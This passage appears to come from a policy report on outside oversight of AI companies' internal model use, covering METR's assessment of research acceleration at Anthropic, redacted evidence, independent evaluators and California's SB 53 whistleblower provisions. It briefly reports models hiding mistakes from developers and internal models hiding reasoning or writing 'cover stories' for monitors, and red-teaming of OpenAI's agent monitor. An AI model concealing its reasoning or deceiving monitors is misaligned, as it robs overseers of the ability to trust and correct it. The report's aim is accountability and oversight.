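Officials had an unusually strong reason to act, because the weaknesses threatened their own secrets. A briefing about a model that hides its mistakes from its developers would be less likely to prompt an urgent response, because it would concern the company's computers, and no federal agency has a duty to act on problems there. The published accounts of the cryptography and Mythos Preview briefings mainly concern what a model can do to the outside world. They do not indicate that officials learned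 how many copies were running, what those copies could reach or how well anyone supervised them.

The company also decides whether to give a briefing at all. It knows what its models have done and can tell officials about an impressive discovery and omit an embarrassing accident without saying anything false. Good officials will ask about more than the company volunteers, but they need some idea of what to ask. The executives briefing them may not know the important facts either, as was the case at OpenAI in early July.

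Secrecy also failed in November. Two days before Anthropic published the lattice papers, the Guardian reported that AI companies were withholding significant findings about cryptography. Rumours spread that AI was about to settle whether P equals NP, a famous problem with large implications for encryption. That week, cryptocurrencies fell sharply and shares in cybersecurity companies rose sharply. Outsiders were alarmed but had too little information to tell which fears were justified. The companies and the administration coordinated the clarification that followed.

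That coordination was sensible in an emergency, but it makes the government a poor independent source on the companies. Officials who help decide what the public hears share some responsibility for it, and will find it awkward to say later that a company told them too late. The joint statement also mentions only the US government. Banks and ministries in other countries rely on the same encryption, and their officials may have learned of the weaknesses from the news.

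The administration has begun to ask for something more formal. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) reports that the companies in the Accord are to hire outside safety auditors by 31 December and have set January dates for control standards and board reviews. Auditors could examine records that a company would not think to bring to a briefing. How useful the audits are will depend on what access the companies give the auditors and whether the auditors can share what they find.

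## METR at Anthropic: an outside evaluator with inside access

When the companies signed the Accord, METR was more than halfway through an inspection of roughly this kind at Anthropic. From 12 August to 29 October 2026, a small METR team studied the company's internal data to find out how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. The team could compare what Anthropic told the public with what it wrote in private, which outsiders can rarely do.

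### "Not yet by a factor of 2"

Anthropic's second Risk Report, published on 14 August, is 186 pages long and covers its models up to 15 July. It disclosed an internal model, Model 2, that was more capable than Mythos 5 and that the company had no plans to release, according to the newsletter AI/TLDR (2026). Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026) adds that staff used the best models extensively for research, and that Claude wrote a "large majority" of the code merged into Anthropic's production systems. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, Mowshowitz (2026) credited the company with revealing a lot that it did not have to, assuming it had not quietly left out the worst.

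The report also assessed the risk from automated R&D, meaning AI that does AI research. Anthropic still rated this risk "low", but with less confidence than before. rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) explains that Anthropic's best task-based tests had saturated, so they could no longer detect much improvement.

Anthropic wrote in the public text that AI had considerably sped up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In a private version that METR read, the company's central estimate was just below two. Anthropic thought this was more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". Brinsa (2026) compares the two texts in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* and reports that METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one of Anthropic's leading indicators. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative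 than "less than two".

The public sentence accurately reflected Anthropic's best guess, but most readers would have taken it to mean that a doubling was some way off. Only someone with the private text could have told them that it might already have happened.

The gap matters because Anthropic's safety framework has an early-warning threshold for AI that dramatically accelerates progress. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) appeared on 5 November, sixteen weeks after the July date it covered. METR agreed that the July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold.

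METR had been harsher about the February report, writing in May that it did not adequately support its conclusion about automated R&D (METR, 2026). Anthropic had cited a survey of how staff used its models, which METR thought provided little evidence because of its sample size, framing and coarse questions. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) notes that Anthropic also relied heavily on evidence it had not published. METR had seen some of that evidence in other work but did not examine whether Anthropic was right to leave it out.

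### What the team could see

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) came out on the same day as the review. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), a news summary, reports that the assessment took about two and a half full-time people, who held roughly 15 interviews with staff. They reviewed internal figures on benchmark scores, computing power, headcount and use of AI. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, quotes METR's description of the access as "unprecedented". The access extended to Anthropic's forecasts for a model it had not yet built.

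METR also learned when each model became available to most Anthropic employees. SB 53 does not require companies to disclose this date to anyone. The dates let METR put models that Anthropic never released on the same timeline as those it sold.

METR's access was still limited. It worked from records and interviews, and neither requested nor received permission to try the unreleased models, so it relied on Anthropic for their scores. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, points out that METR also lacked unrestricted access to internal systems. Anthropic could decline individual requests. Midway through, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between making models more capable and making them safer. METR had not yet reached a conclusion, and the public still has no independent answer to that question.

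### How METR estimated the speed-up

METR started from a composite score. The research group Epoch AI designed the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines a model's results on many benchmarks into one number. It uses item response theory, a method from educational testing that estimates question difficulty and test-taker ability together, so it can compare models that took different tests. Anthropic runs its own version on about 300 models and hundreds of benchmarks, most of them internal. *Epoch AI*, an online profile of the group, warns that Anthropic's scores are not directly comparable with the public ones.

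METR then compared how fast Anthropic's scores had risen before and after October 2025. In its main analysis, they rose 1.9 times as fast afterwards (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8).

The interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. A bigger problem is that ability, unlike length, has no natural unit. The distance between two scores depends on how hard the analyst assumes the tasks between them to be, and a different assumption can make a sharp acceleration look gentle. Across METR's alternative analyses, the estimate ranged from 1.1, which is hardly any acceleration, to 2.9, and most of these analyses fitted the data about equally well.

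METR got a lower figure, 1.4, when it included models from all developers. It suggests this may be because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, making the later rise look steeper than it was, or because Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than its rivals do.

The unreleased models affected the result. Mowshowitz writes that someone who looked only at public models could argue that Anthropic's scores had jumped once, with Mythos, and then kept rising at the old rate. The internal models make that argument hard to maintain, and recent additions raised the estimate from about 1.7 to 1.9. METR also tests public models, which does not require access to private records. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, found that the relevant abilities were also getting harder to measure. But a study of public models has no data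 on a model like Model 2, which Anthropic does not intend to release.

METR's overall judgement drew on more than the index. Most of the team concluded that, as of October 2026, Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. METR said that a rate nearer 1.3 or 3 times the old one would not have surprised it. A well-specified task has a result that somebody can check, such as code that passes its tests, and METR is uncertain how progress on such tasks relates to less tidy work. In the opening sentence of a story for a much larger audience, the Associated Press reported that Anthropic was developing its systems "around twice as quickly as it was a year ago", but did not mention the kind of task. Scripps News carried the story as *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026).

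### How much of it was AI

METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. It guesses that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration by October 2026, though other factors probably played a large part in late 2025. One researcher said people used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to implement, and that they now tried far more of them with AI. Another thought hiring was probably the biggest factor. Anthropic's staff did not agree on how much of the gain came from AI, which makes the 80% estimate less certain.

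In informal polls on the company's chat system, staff estimated that the best internal model made them about 12 times as fast at their own work, which METR treated as very loose evidence. In April, Anthropic had published the same kind of estimate for Mythos Preview, at about four times, and Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* asked the company for basic information such as what the question had been. METR could at least learn that staff had voted with emoji in the later polls. Neither figure is good evidence of the company's overall pace, because an engineer who sets up an experiment in an hour may still wait days for the result.

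METR found that models could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training on their own, though researchers described "signs of life". Anthropic's public account, *When AI builds itself*, places the company at a similar stage, with agents that run code and delegate hours of work to other agents but do not build and train models themselves.

METR's "about twice" and Anthropic's "not yet by a factor of 2" contradict each other less than they seem to. If AI caused 80% of a doubling, AI alone would have raised the pace to about 1.8 times the earlier rate. But METR was comparing Anthropic's research with a period when staff already had some help from AI, whereas Anthropic was comparing it with what it would have achieved without AI. Measured against no AI, the figure would be higher than 1.8. The two estimates also describe different months. Based on the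 available numbers, the true figure could be above or below two, which was also Anthropic's private view.

### The redacted evidence

Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information, and it removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative. It said it aimed to remove confidential information that "could accelerate other AI developers". METR's list of what it saw but could not describe includes estimates of algorithmic progress, key intermediate measures, and details of the bottlenecks that might slow the company. Lorica reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. This may be the most alarming conclusion in the assessment, and readers have very little means of checking it.

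Anthropic's reason for the redactions is serious. Evidence of how much a company has sped up often also shows how it did so, and a rival who copied the method would speed up too. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder who oversees Anthropic's safety framework, acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, and said that many of METR's conclusions matched his own. METR recorded Anthropic's reason without endorsing it, and said that readers had to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal".

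Mowshowitz reads METR as implying that the redacted evidence makes a stronger case than the published evidence. That reading goes somewhat too far, because METR says that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations and that both its own researchers and Anthropic's were unsure how to put it together. A reader who saw all the evidence might be less certain than METR's headline suggests, or more alarmed.

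The assessment was still very valuable. Mowshowitz notes that METR's own team had not expected substantial acceleration, and that Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research had forecast a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year. If private data moved METR from that expectation to "about twice", then even outsiders who study the question professionally had been misjudging the pace of research because they lacked access to such data.

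### What protects METR's independence

METR controlled its own methods and conclusions. It could publish its highest-level conclusions about risk freely, and it could say whether Anthropic had redacted anything and whether a finding depended on the redacted material. If a company removed only the evidence that made it look bad, readers would see a grim conclusion drawn from reassuring data and would reasonably discount it, unless the evaluator could at least tell them that something was missing and where.

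METR took no payment from Anthropic, which gave it free use of its models for the work. Free usage gives METR a smaller stake than an audit fee would, but METR does rely on such help. It says on its website that OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon have also provided access and free usage, which it uses for research and engineering as well as evaluations. Access is scarcer than free usage, and METR acknowledges that criticising Anthropic's redactions could affect its future access to companies, a worry it also had after the July intrusion.

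METR also disclosed that Anthropic had offered a job to one member of the team, who declined it. A colleague without that conflict reviewed the member's work. Few people have these skills and the companies pay well, so such conflicts will probably recur.

*Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) answered with a flat no in September, two months before the assessment appeared. Gyges was responding to Dario Amodei, who had proposed that every frontier company give a team of outside evaluators permanent, "employee-like" access, and had committed Anthropic to doing so. Amodei compared the evaluators to the supervisors whom regulators place inside banks. Gyges objected that METR has too few staff, that it has social ties to AI companies' employees, which METR acknowledges, and that it shares a research centre with some of them. Auditors of company accounts could not work under such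 conditions. Gyges also pointed out that Anthropic can withdraw METR's authority at any time.

METR's conduct since then partly answers this. In the same week, it published a disagreement with Anthropic over a threshold in Anthropic's safety framework and complained about redactions, which an evaluator anxious to please would not have done. The objection about authority is much stronger. A bank supervisor can legally require a bank to hand over documents. When Anthropic dropped the check of how it divided its computing power, METR could disclose this but could not make Anthropic go through with the check.

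On 15 October Anthropic announced that it had begun to give a METR team the promised access. *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) set out Anthropic's criteria for evaluators, including that they hold no equity in the company they evaluate. Anthropic also decides who meets them. It was also working with SecureBio and Accenture, and was in early talks with others, including Hugging Face. Having several evaluators would make each one easier to replace, but it would also make it harder for a company to explain away an unwelcome finding that two of them shared.

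Evaluators also create a security risk. Attackers stole a METR key for using public models in March 2026, and in May they tried to reach internal data through an entry point METR had left exposed by mistake. METR (2026) believes they obtained nothing sensitive and calls both incidents near-misses. Under METR's *How We Protect Confidential Information* (2026), only the researchers directly involved may know about a company's unreleased models, which they refer to by codename. This protects the company, but it also means few people even inside METR can check a colleague's reading of the most sensitive evidence.

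### An admission to investors

Five days after METR published, Anthropic filed an amended S-1, the form a company submits to the US Securities and Exchange Commission before selling shares to the public. In it, Anthropic said it had met its threshold for AI-accelerated progress, which applies if the company either observes the acceleration or expects it. Anthropic said it was relying on its overall rate of progress and its expectations of future models, not on "what we have observed from current models".

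Ajeya Cotra of METR had concluded from the assessment and Anthropic's framework that the threshold appeared to have been crossed already. Anthropic's August report was wrong if the company had already observed the acceleration in its July models, but could stand if it merely expected acceleration in November. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that might settle the question.

Securities law has some advantages over SB 53 for revealing information about internal models, though it was not designed for that. Registration statements are public. A company that misstates or omits an important fact in one can be liable to the people who bought its shares, even if they cannot prove it meant to deceive them. For a company of Anthropic's size, that liability could far exceed SB 53's $1 million penalty, so its lawyers have a strong reason to check the facts with researchers before it files.

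However, a fact counts as important only if it matters to investors. A model that hid its mistakes from its developers might not qualify, and a company can describe a danger in general terms without naming the model, the date or the number of copies running. Companies that stay private and raise money from a few large funds file no such document. Google's parent, Alphabet, is already listed, but it is so large that its reports may give only a sentence to the pace of one laboratory's research. Mowshowitz would have Congress subpoena Anthropic for the full, unredacted assessment, which no share offering will reveal.

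### Google DeepMind's two accounts

In October, while METR was still at work, Google DeepMind reported the opposite conclusion about itself. It found no significant speed-up in its progress, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026). Its internal capability index had risen at a steady rate. AI wrote most of its production code, but a person still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes. One model, Gemini 4 Argon, had scored above the trend, which the company credited to more computing power and organisational investment.

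In an interview published on 29 November, however, Google DeepMind's chief called recursive self-improvement a major factor in the laboratory's recent gains, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026). The term refers to AI that helps build its successors.

Both statements could be true. The October report may describe an earlier period than the interview does. AI might also be contributing a great deal while the overall pace stays level, because each improvement is harder to find than the last. Or the chief of a company racing its rivals may have used a fashionable phrase loosely. To choose between these explanations, an outsider would need the index, the dates of the internal models and some account of what researchers did with them. METR had much of this at Anthropic, but no outsider is known to have had it at DeepMind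 for this question.

| Who | What they compared | Result | Outside check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, August | Its research with AI and without it | Significantly faster, "not yet by a factor of 2" | METR read the private version |
| Google DeepMind, October | Its capability index over time | No significant speed-up | None known |
| METR, November | Anthropic's progress since October 2025 and in the 19 months before | About twice as fast on well-specified tasks | Public sees only part of the evidence |
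| DeepMind's chief, November | Nothing stated | AI help a major factor in recent gains | None known |

Comparing the two companies is also hard, because each tracks its progress with its own index and nobody outside can run both sets of models through the same private tests. Anthropic reports that Claude writes a "large majority" of its code, and DeepMind reports that 88% of its changes involve a person. Both may describe the same situation, in which the model writes the code and an engineer directs it, even though they sound like opposites.

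### Access at other companies

METR has worked inside other companies, but not on the pace of their research. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) covers Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, and assesses whether AI agents inside a company could deliberately cause harm there. Backlist's *METR's first Frontier Risk Report* reproduces the terms. The companies let METR test internal models and read their reasoning. METR wrote each company a private report. The company decided which of its non-public evidence the public report could include, but had no editorial control. METR says that, unless the report notes otherwise, no redaction mattered to its conclusions.

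Four rivals accepted the same arrangement at once, which weakens the argument that no company can risk opening up alone. The arrangement covered 16 February to 16 March, including the first three weeks in which Anthropic's staff widely used Mythos Preview. Whether or not METR tested that model, its confidentiality rules would have stopped it from telling anyone that the model existed. An outside evaluator can therefore have access at the right time without the public learning about a model any sooner.

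OpenAI has used METR mainly to test models and safeguards. METR evaluated GPT-5 in 2025 and also lists an evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol before its release. The GPT-5 redactions were minor compared with Anthropic's. Answering a question on the forum LessWrong, Sato said they covered some details of a checklist of assurances from OpenAI, some longer extracts of the model's reasoning, and context about an interim report. None of them affected METR's conclusions. The difference probably reflects the subject more than the company, since describing what a model can do on a test helps rivals much less than describing how its maker's research is speeding up.

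More recently, METR and Redwood Research spent three weeks inside OpenAI attacking the system that monitors its internal agents, as it stood on and before 21 July. Bot Mutiny reports that they found vulnerabilities. OpenAI says it has patched those that affected its working systems, but METR has not verified this.

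## Employee reporting under SB 53 and other laws

An outside evaluator sees a company's records by invitation for a few weeks, but employees see internal use every day. They know which jobs a new model runs overnight, whether anybody reads the monitor's alerts, and how well the company's private discussions match its published risk report. Unless a model attacks somebody outside, as one did at Hugging Face, an employee's report may be the only account of internal use that the company has not edited.

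Employees are imperfect sources because much of their pay comes in shares and each sees only part of the company. Some Anthropic staff, for example, overestimated how much Mythos Preview had contributed to research.

SB 53 added a whistleblower chapter to California's Labor Code. The chapter gives strong rights to a small group of employees, while most of their colleagues still rely on an older, narrower law.

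### Who may report, and to whom

SB 53 gives its new rights to a "covered employee", someone "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents". A researcher who tests whether models deceive their overseers should qualify, and so should a security engineer who guards the weights. An engineer who only writes code with the model almost certainly does not. Many people fall in between, such as whoever was on call when OpenAI's monitoring tool raised its June alert. The act does not specify whether the responsibility has to appear in a job description. Ganz and Koch call the group "ambiguously defined" in *SB 53 protects whistleblowers in AI — but asks a lot in return*. Koch founded the AI Whistleblower Initiative, a non-profit that helps insiders raise concerns.

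A covered employee may report a breach of SB 53's rules for developers, or activities that pose a "specific and substantial danger" to public health or safety from a catastrophic risk. As in the rest of the act, the threshold for catastrophic risk is more than 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage. The employee needs only "reasonable cause to believe" that the information shows one of these things, so an employee who makes an honest and reasonable mistake is still protected. The chapter also covers any general-purpose model made by a frontier developer, including models below the 10^26 threshold.

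SB 53 protects disclosures to the Attorney General, a federal authority, a manager, or another covered employee with the power to investigate or correct the problem. Luskin (2025), in *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections*, points out that the text does not specify whether "Attorney General" means the state or federal one, or whether a member of Congress is a "federal authority". The first term most naturally refers to California's Attorney General, since the same act requires the Attorney General to report to the state Legislature on what covered employees disclose, but it is less clear whether the second includes members of Congress.

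Cal OES is missing from the list, although it receives developers' incident reports and internal-use summaries. A covered employee who thinks a summary is false has clearer legal protection when reporting it to the Attorney General, who can sue. The employee can call the Attorney General's existing whistleblower hotline, whose staff must keep the caller's identity confidential during their initial review.

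Developers may not use a policy or contract to prevent these disclosures. They must also tell covered employees about their rights by posting a notice at work or sending a written notice each year.

### The anonymous channel

Large developers must also provide a way for covered employees to report concerns anonymously inside the company. For these reports, the employee needs only a good-faith belief, a lower standard than reasonable cause. The company must update the employee monthly on its investigation and any action it has taken in response. At least once a quarter, it must share the reports and its responses with its officers and directors, except any the employee has accused.

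This could help with the problem OpenAI had in July, when important facts did not reach the people making decisions. But a quarterly deadline would have been too slow. If an employee had reported the message board on 27 June, the company could lawfully have waited until September to tell its directors.

Anonymity may also be weak in practice. If only 30 people can use an unreleased model, a detailed complaint about it will help identify its author, and a vague one will be hard to investigate. The company does not have to tell any official what employees report through the channel, so a well-run channel can improve its conduct without outsiders learning anything.

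### When a company retaliates

Suppose a safety researcher reports a danger in May and loses their job in a reorganisation in June. In court, the researcher first has to show that the report was more likely than not a "contributing factor" in the dismissal, even if it was not the main reason. The company then has to show by "clear and convincing evidence", a much higher standard, that it would have dismissed the researcher anyway for legitimate reasons. This helps the researcher, because the company holds most of the evidence about why it acted.

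The researcher can also ask for a court order before the trial. A judge must grant appropriate relief if there is reasonable cause to believe that the company broke the law, and must consider whether the company's conduct would deter other covered employees from speaking up. The order could put the researcher back at work while the case continues, and an appeal does not suspend it.

Under SB 53, a court can award lawyers' fees to a researcher who wins a retaliation case, but Luskin notes that the act does not specify back pay, compensatory damages or punitive damages. The act's $1 million penalty does not cover retaliation, and companies can keep contracts that send disputes to private arbitration. The researcher could combine the act's remedies with those in other state laws.

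Unvested shares, which an employee has been promised but has not yet earned, are a particular worry for employees considering a report. *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (Gitau, Sayidali et al., 2026) cites self-reported figures suggesting that a typical Anthropic engineer earns about $557,000 a year, with 44% to 57% of it in equity. Courts have not settled whether a dismissed employee can recover unvested shares. Senior staff tend to have the most at stake and are the most likely to know about serious problems.

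### Everyone else

Earlier drafts of SB 53 protected contractors, advisers and board members as well as employees. The September 2025 amendments, which also made the internal-use summaries confidential, removed the protections for non-employees. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection noted that this excluded outside auditors and red-teamers, who attack a model to find its weaknesses. Ganz and Koch add that a company can use a non-disclosure agreement to stop an outside evaluator from warning a regulator, even about an imminent risk of mass harm, though they think a good lawyer might still argue that the act covers some contractors. METR could publish its main conclusions about Anthropic because its agreement allowed it to, but California law did not guarantee it that freedom.

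Section 1102.5 of the Labor Code, California's general whistleblower law, still protects employees outside the covered group who report what they have reasonable cause to believe is a violation of the law. It does not cover reports of conduct that is dangerous but legal, so Governor Newsom's working group suggested considering broader protection for AI workers. The working group gave the example of a company that released a model without following its own safety policy, which might not break any law.

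SB 53 partly closed that gap for everyone. Large developers now have a legal duty to follow their published frameworks, so breaking a safety promise can be illegal. The act also states that employees not covered by the new chapter's special rights can use section 1102.5 to report violations of SB 53, so any engineer or office manager at a large developer can report it for breaking its framework. This will probably benefit more people than the special rights will.

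### A worried engineer

In a hypothetical case, an engineer who maintains computers at a large developer notices that copies of a new internal model run every night with permission to edit training code, and that the company's monitoring system does not record what the copies do. Nothing has gone wrong. The company says in its framework that it monitors internal use "as appropriate".

The engineer is probably not a covered employee, so SB 53 does not protect a warning about the danger, however serious. Section 1102.5 protects only reports of a suspected violation of the law, and it is hard to find one. SB 53 requires the company to describe how it manages the risks of internal use, but not to monitor anything. If the company has told Cal OES that it monitors all its agents, it has probably broken the law, but the engineer cannot see the confidential summary where it would have said so.

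The obvious step is to tell a manager, but neither law clearly protects the engineer if the manager resents it. The company may open its anonymous channel to people outside the covered group, but it doesn't have to. The engineer could instead tell a colleague on the safety team, who is covered. But that colleague would need reasonable cause to believe that the missing records create a danger of mass casualties or enormous damage, and a gap in monitoring alone does not show that.

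If the company fired the engineer, the engineer might still have a claim under California common law, which lets employees sue over dismissals that violate public policy. Luskin thinks this gives AI workers significant rights without SB 53's thresholds. But the engineer would have to lose the job first, and then persuade a court that the dismissal violated public policy.

The result changes with small changes in the facts. The table assumes that each person reports to the state Attorney General.

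| What the employee knows | Engineer outside the safety team | Covered safety researcher |
|---|---|---|
| Agents run unmonitored, and the framework promises monitoring "as appropriate" | Probably not protected | Protected only with reasonable cause to believe there is a catastrophic danger |
| Agents run unmonitored, and the framework promises to monitor all of them | Protected by section 1102.5 | Protected by SB 53 and section 1102.5 |
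| Tests suggest that the model could carry out a mass-casualty attack unaided, and the company has followed every rule | Probably not protected | Protected by SB 53 |

A company can therefore reduce its employees' protection by writing a vague framework. In the first two rows, the engineer knows the same facts, and only the company's wording differs.

### The critics and the sponsors

Some of the bill's early supporters were unhappy with the final version. The Signals Network, which supports whistleblowers in the technology industry, said that narrowing the group threatened transparency. Tracy Rosenberg of the campaign group Oakland Privacy said that an employee would need "a crystal ball" to prove that a particular risk would cause that much damage. *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) compares SB 53 with federal laws for aviation, cars and railways,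 which protect employees and contractors who report any safety hazard.

The critics are right that SB 53's protections are narrow, but they overstate one point. Winshell writes that the act protects most reports only after injury or death has occurred, and Luskin reads it similarly. Both rely on the act's list of critical safety incidents, most of which involve actual harm. But the whistleblower chapter uses that list only to define who is covered, namely people whose job is to manage the risk of such incidents. Those employees may report a danger from a "foreseeable and material risk", which need not have caused any harm yet. Rosenberg's objection is also too strong, since an employee needs reasonable cause and does not have to prove the forecast, although it is still hard for one person to judge whether a problem might kill 50 people or only five.

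Senator Wiener told the San Francisco Public Press in November 2025 that he thought the law protected employees "before or after" harm, which is the better reading. He also defended the law as a bold step because it covers safety practices that may not be illegal. Such protection is new for California's AI companies, but other dangerous industries have had it for years.

Sunny Gandhi, vice president of political affairs at Encode, an advocacy group that co-sponsored the bill, gave a fuller defence. He said that if too many people had these protections, more people might use them unfairly against companies. He also wanted to protect trade secrets, and said that AI companies had pressed Wiener's team about the publicity and economic harm that insiders could cause. Wiener's staff acknowledged talks with TechNet, a trade group, and "technical assistance" from Anthropic. Wiener said he could not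 recall the reasons for the late amendments, and a legislative committee declined to release his office's direct communications about them.

Gandhi's concern about secrets is a weak argument against letting more people talk to the Attorney General, because covered employees' reports are exempt from public-records requests and the Attorney General must strongly consider trade secrets before passing the reports on. The concern would be a good argument against protecting leaks to the press, but SB 53 does not protect them.

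His concern about numbers is more reasonable, because many poor reports could make the good ones hard to find. The state may also struggle to judge the reports. Ganz and Koch cite a survey by Koch's organisation in which every respondent from a frontier company doubted that the government would understand and act on their concerns. They do not say how many people answered, and worried employees were probably more likely to take part. The Attorney General's office has since said it is hiring an AI expert.

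Business groups objected from the other side, saying that existing law already covered AI workers and that a special rule for one industry would cause confusion. They also called the phrase "specific and substantial danger" too subjective, particularly in research, where experts may disagree about what is risky. The critics agree that this threshold is vague, which makes it harder for companies to know what they must tolerate and for employees to know when they are protected.

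### Speaking in public

Neither SB 53 nor section 1102.5 protects an employee simply for talking to a journalist or posting online, though most of what the public has learned from insiders came out this way.

The main precedent dates from 2024, when OpenAI was asking departing employees to sign agreements not to criticise the company. William Saunders, a former OpenAI researcher, told a Senate hearing that people who refused would lose all their equity, and that those who signed could not reveal that they had signed. Another researcher, Daniel Kokotajlo, refused, risking nearly $2 million of vested shares. OpenAI backed down after press coverage, according to *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026). In June 2024, thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about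 Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They complained that confidentiality agreements silenced them and that ordinary whistleblower law did not help, because many of the risks they feared were not yet illegal.

SB 53 would stop a company from using such an agreement to keep a covered employee from going to the Attorney General. It does not ban a promise to avoid public criticism, as long as the promise leaves official reporting channels open. It also has no provisions on former employees, who are most likely to have signed such a promise.

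Two episodes in 2026 show how little official reporting channels have changed what outsiders learn. In January, OpenAI dismissed a senior safety executive weeks after she objected to a product launch and raised concerns about child safety. The company said that she had discriminated against a male employee, which she denies, and that her objections were irrelevant to the dismissal. Sayidali and colleagues treat the case as a warning, because outsiders can rarely establish whether a dismissal was retaliation. The case is weak evidence about internal use, since her objections concerned a product for customers.

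The more relevant disclosure came in November from Mills's sources, some of whom worked at Anthropic and OpenAI. They said that the most advanced internal models had sometimes hidden their reasoning or written a "cover story" to satisfy the people monitoring them. Several employees feared that executives would put profits ahead of safety. Hiding reasoning from monitors resembles the kind of deception that SB 53 lists as a critical safety incident. A covered employee with good evidence of it might have been protected in reporting it to the Attorney General, but the sources spoke to a reporter and had to rely on anonymity.

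In response to the article, OpenAI said it had adopted safety requirements that could slow its releases, and Anthropic said it had delayed the first stage of training a recent model to improve security. Readers still could not check the claim about hidden reasoning, which Mills did not tie to any named model or test. An official with the same information could have asked which model was involved and what the monitors had recorded.

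No report by a frontier-company employee to the Attorney General under SB 53 has become public. The law keeps such reports confidential, so their absence from the public record is weak evidence that no one has made one.

### The federal bill

The *AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, a U.S. Senate bill, would protect many more people than SB 53 does. Senator Chuck Grassley, a Republican, introduced it in May 2025 with colleagues from both parties. It would cover current and former employees and independent contractors, who could report a violation of federal law or a "substantial and specific danger" to public safety, public health or national security, with no minimum number of casualties. It would protect disclosures to members of Congress as well as to regulators, provide reinstatement and double back pay, and prevent companies from forcing claims into arbitration.

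The worried engineer would have a better but not certain case under this bill. Gitau and colleagues, who support the bill, point out that it protects a report of danger only if the company failed "to appropriately respond". The bill doesn't define an appropriate response, so a company could argue that a single meeting was enough. The bill also doesn't cover violations of state law, so an employee reporting a breach of SB 53 would need to show a federal violation or a substantial danger.

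Evaluators might remain unprotected, since METR's researchers, for example, are neither employees nor independent contractors of the companies they inspect. Employees on work visas could lose the right to stay in the country along with their jobs, and the bill does not address this. It also does not protect public disclosure, which Gitau and colleagues would protect when official channels have failed or the danger is serious and imminent.

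The bill has made little progress on its own. As of a June 2026 update, Legisletter's tracking page, *S. 1792*, listed no action since the Senate referred the bill to committee on the day Grassley introduced it. A companion bill in the House had received no votes by January. In September, Stanciuc (2026) found no timetable for a vote on any of three other AI bills (*Sen.John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday*).

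Grassley and Senator Chris Coons, a Democrat, therefore proposed an amendment in June 2026 that would add nearly identical protections to the annual defence bill, which Congress treats as essential. By mid-October the full House and the Senate Armed Services Committee had each passed a version of the bill (Cooper and Burke, 2026, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate*). To become law, the amendment must be in the final text that both chambers approve. Nothing indicates that Congress had enacted it by early December.

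Other federal legislation could reduce employees' current protection. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) describes a Senate draft that would override state AI laws. If a final version displaced SB 53, section 1102.5 would probably survive as a general employment law, but employees would have less to report under it, because breaking a published safety framework might no longer be illegal.

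### Reporting to Europe

The EU's AI Office, which supervises general-purpose models, has opened a whistleblowing channel for AI. Ganz and Koch suggest that American insiders might prefer this channel if the United States has no equivalent staffed by experts. Someone at a company's California office could use it to describe a model that will soon be sold in Europe, and officials who specialise in AI would read the report.

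The channel has two weaknesses for purely internal use. European officials may be unable to act on what they learn about a model that a company uses only in its American offices. Protection from retaliation also depends mainly on the law of the country where the employee works. An engineer dismissed by a San Francisco company for writing to Brussels would have to go to an American court, and SB 53 protects reports to federal authorities but not to foreign ones.

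### The Attorney General's first count

From 1 January 2027, California's Attorney General must send the Legislature and the governor an annual report on disclosures by covered employees. The report must contain only anonymous, aggregated information and may not include anything that would reveal trade secrets or compromise an employee's confidentiality. The first report should provide the first official evidence of whether anyone has used the new rights.

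The report's figures will be easy to misread because it has to include only covered employees' disclosures that the Attorney General has reviewed. It can omit an engineer's disclosure under section 1102.5 that a company broke its framework, or a safety researcher's disclosure to a federal agency or through the company's anonymous channel. A count of zero could mean that the companies are behaving well, that employees don't know their rights, or that they don't trust the state to understand them. If the report shows several disclosures about internal use, legislators will have a reason to ask what the companies told Cal OES about the same events in their confidential summaries.

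## Proposals for disclosing and checking internal use

Employees who speak up usually do so because they think something has gone wrong. To learn what internal use looks like in an ordinary week, outsiders need regular reports and a way to check them. In 2026, researchers and California officials proposed ways to provide both. The proposals differ in what they would reveal, who could verify it and how much they would cost.

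### Fifteen questions for a developer

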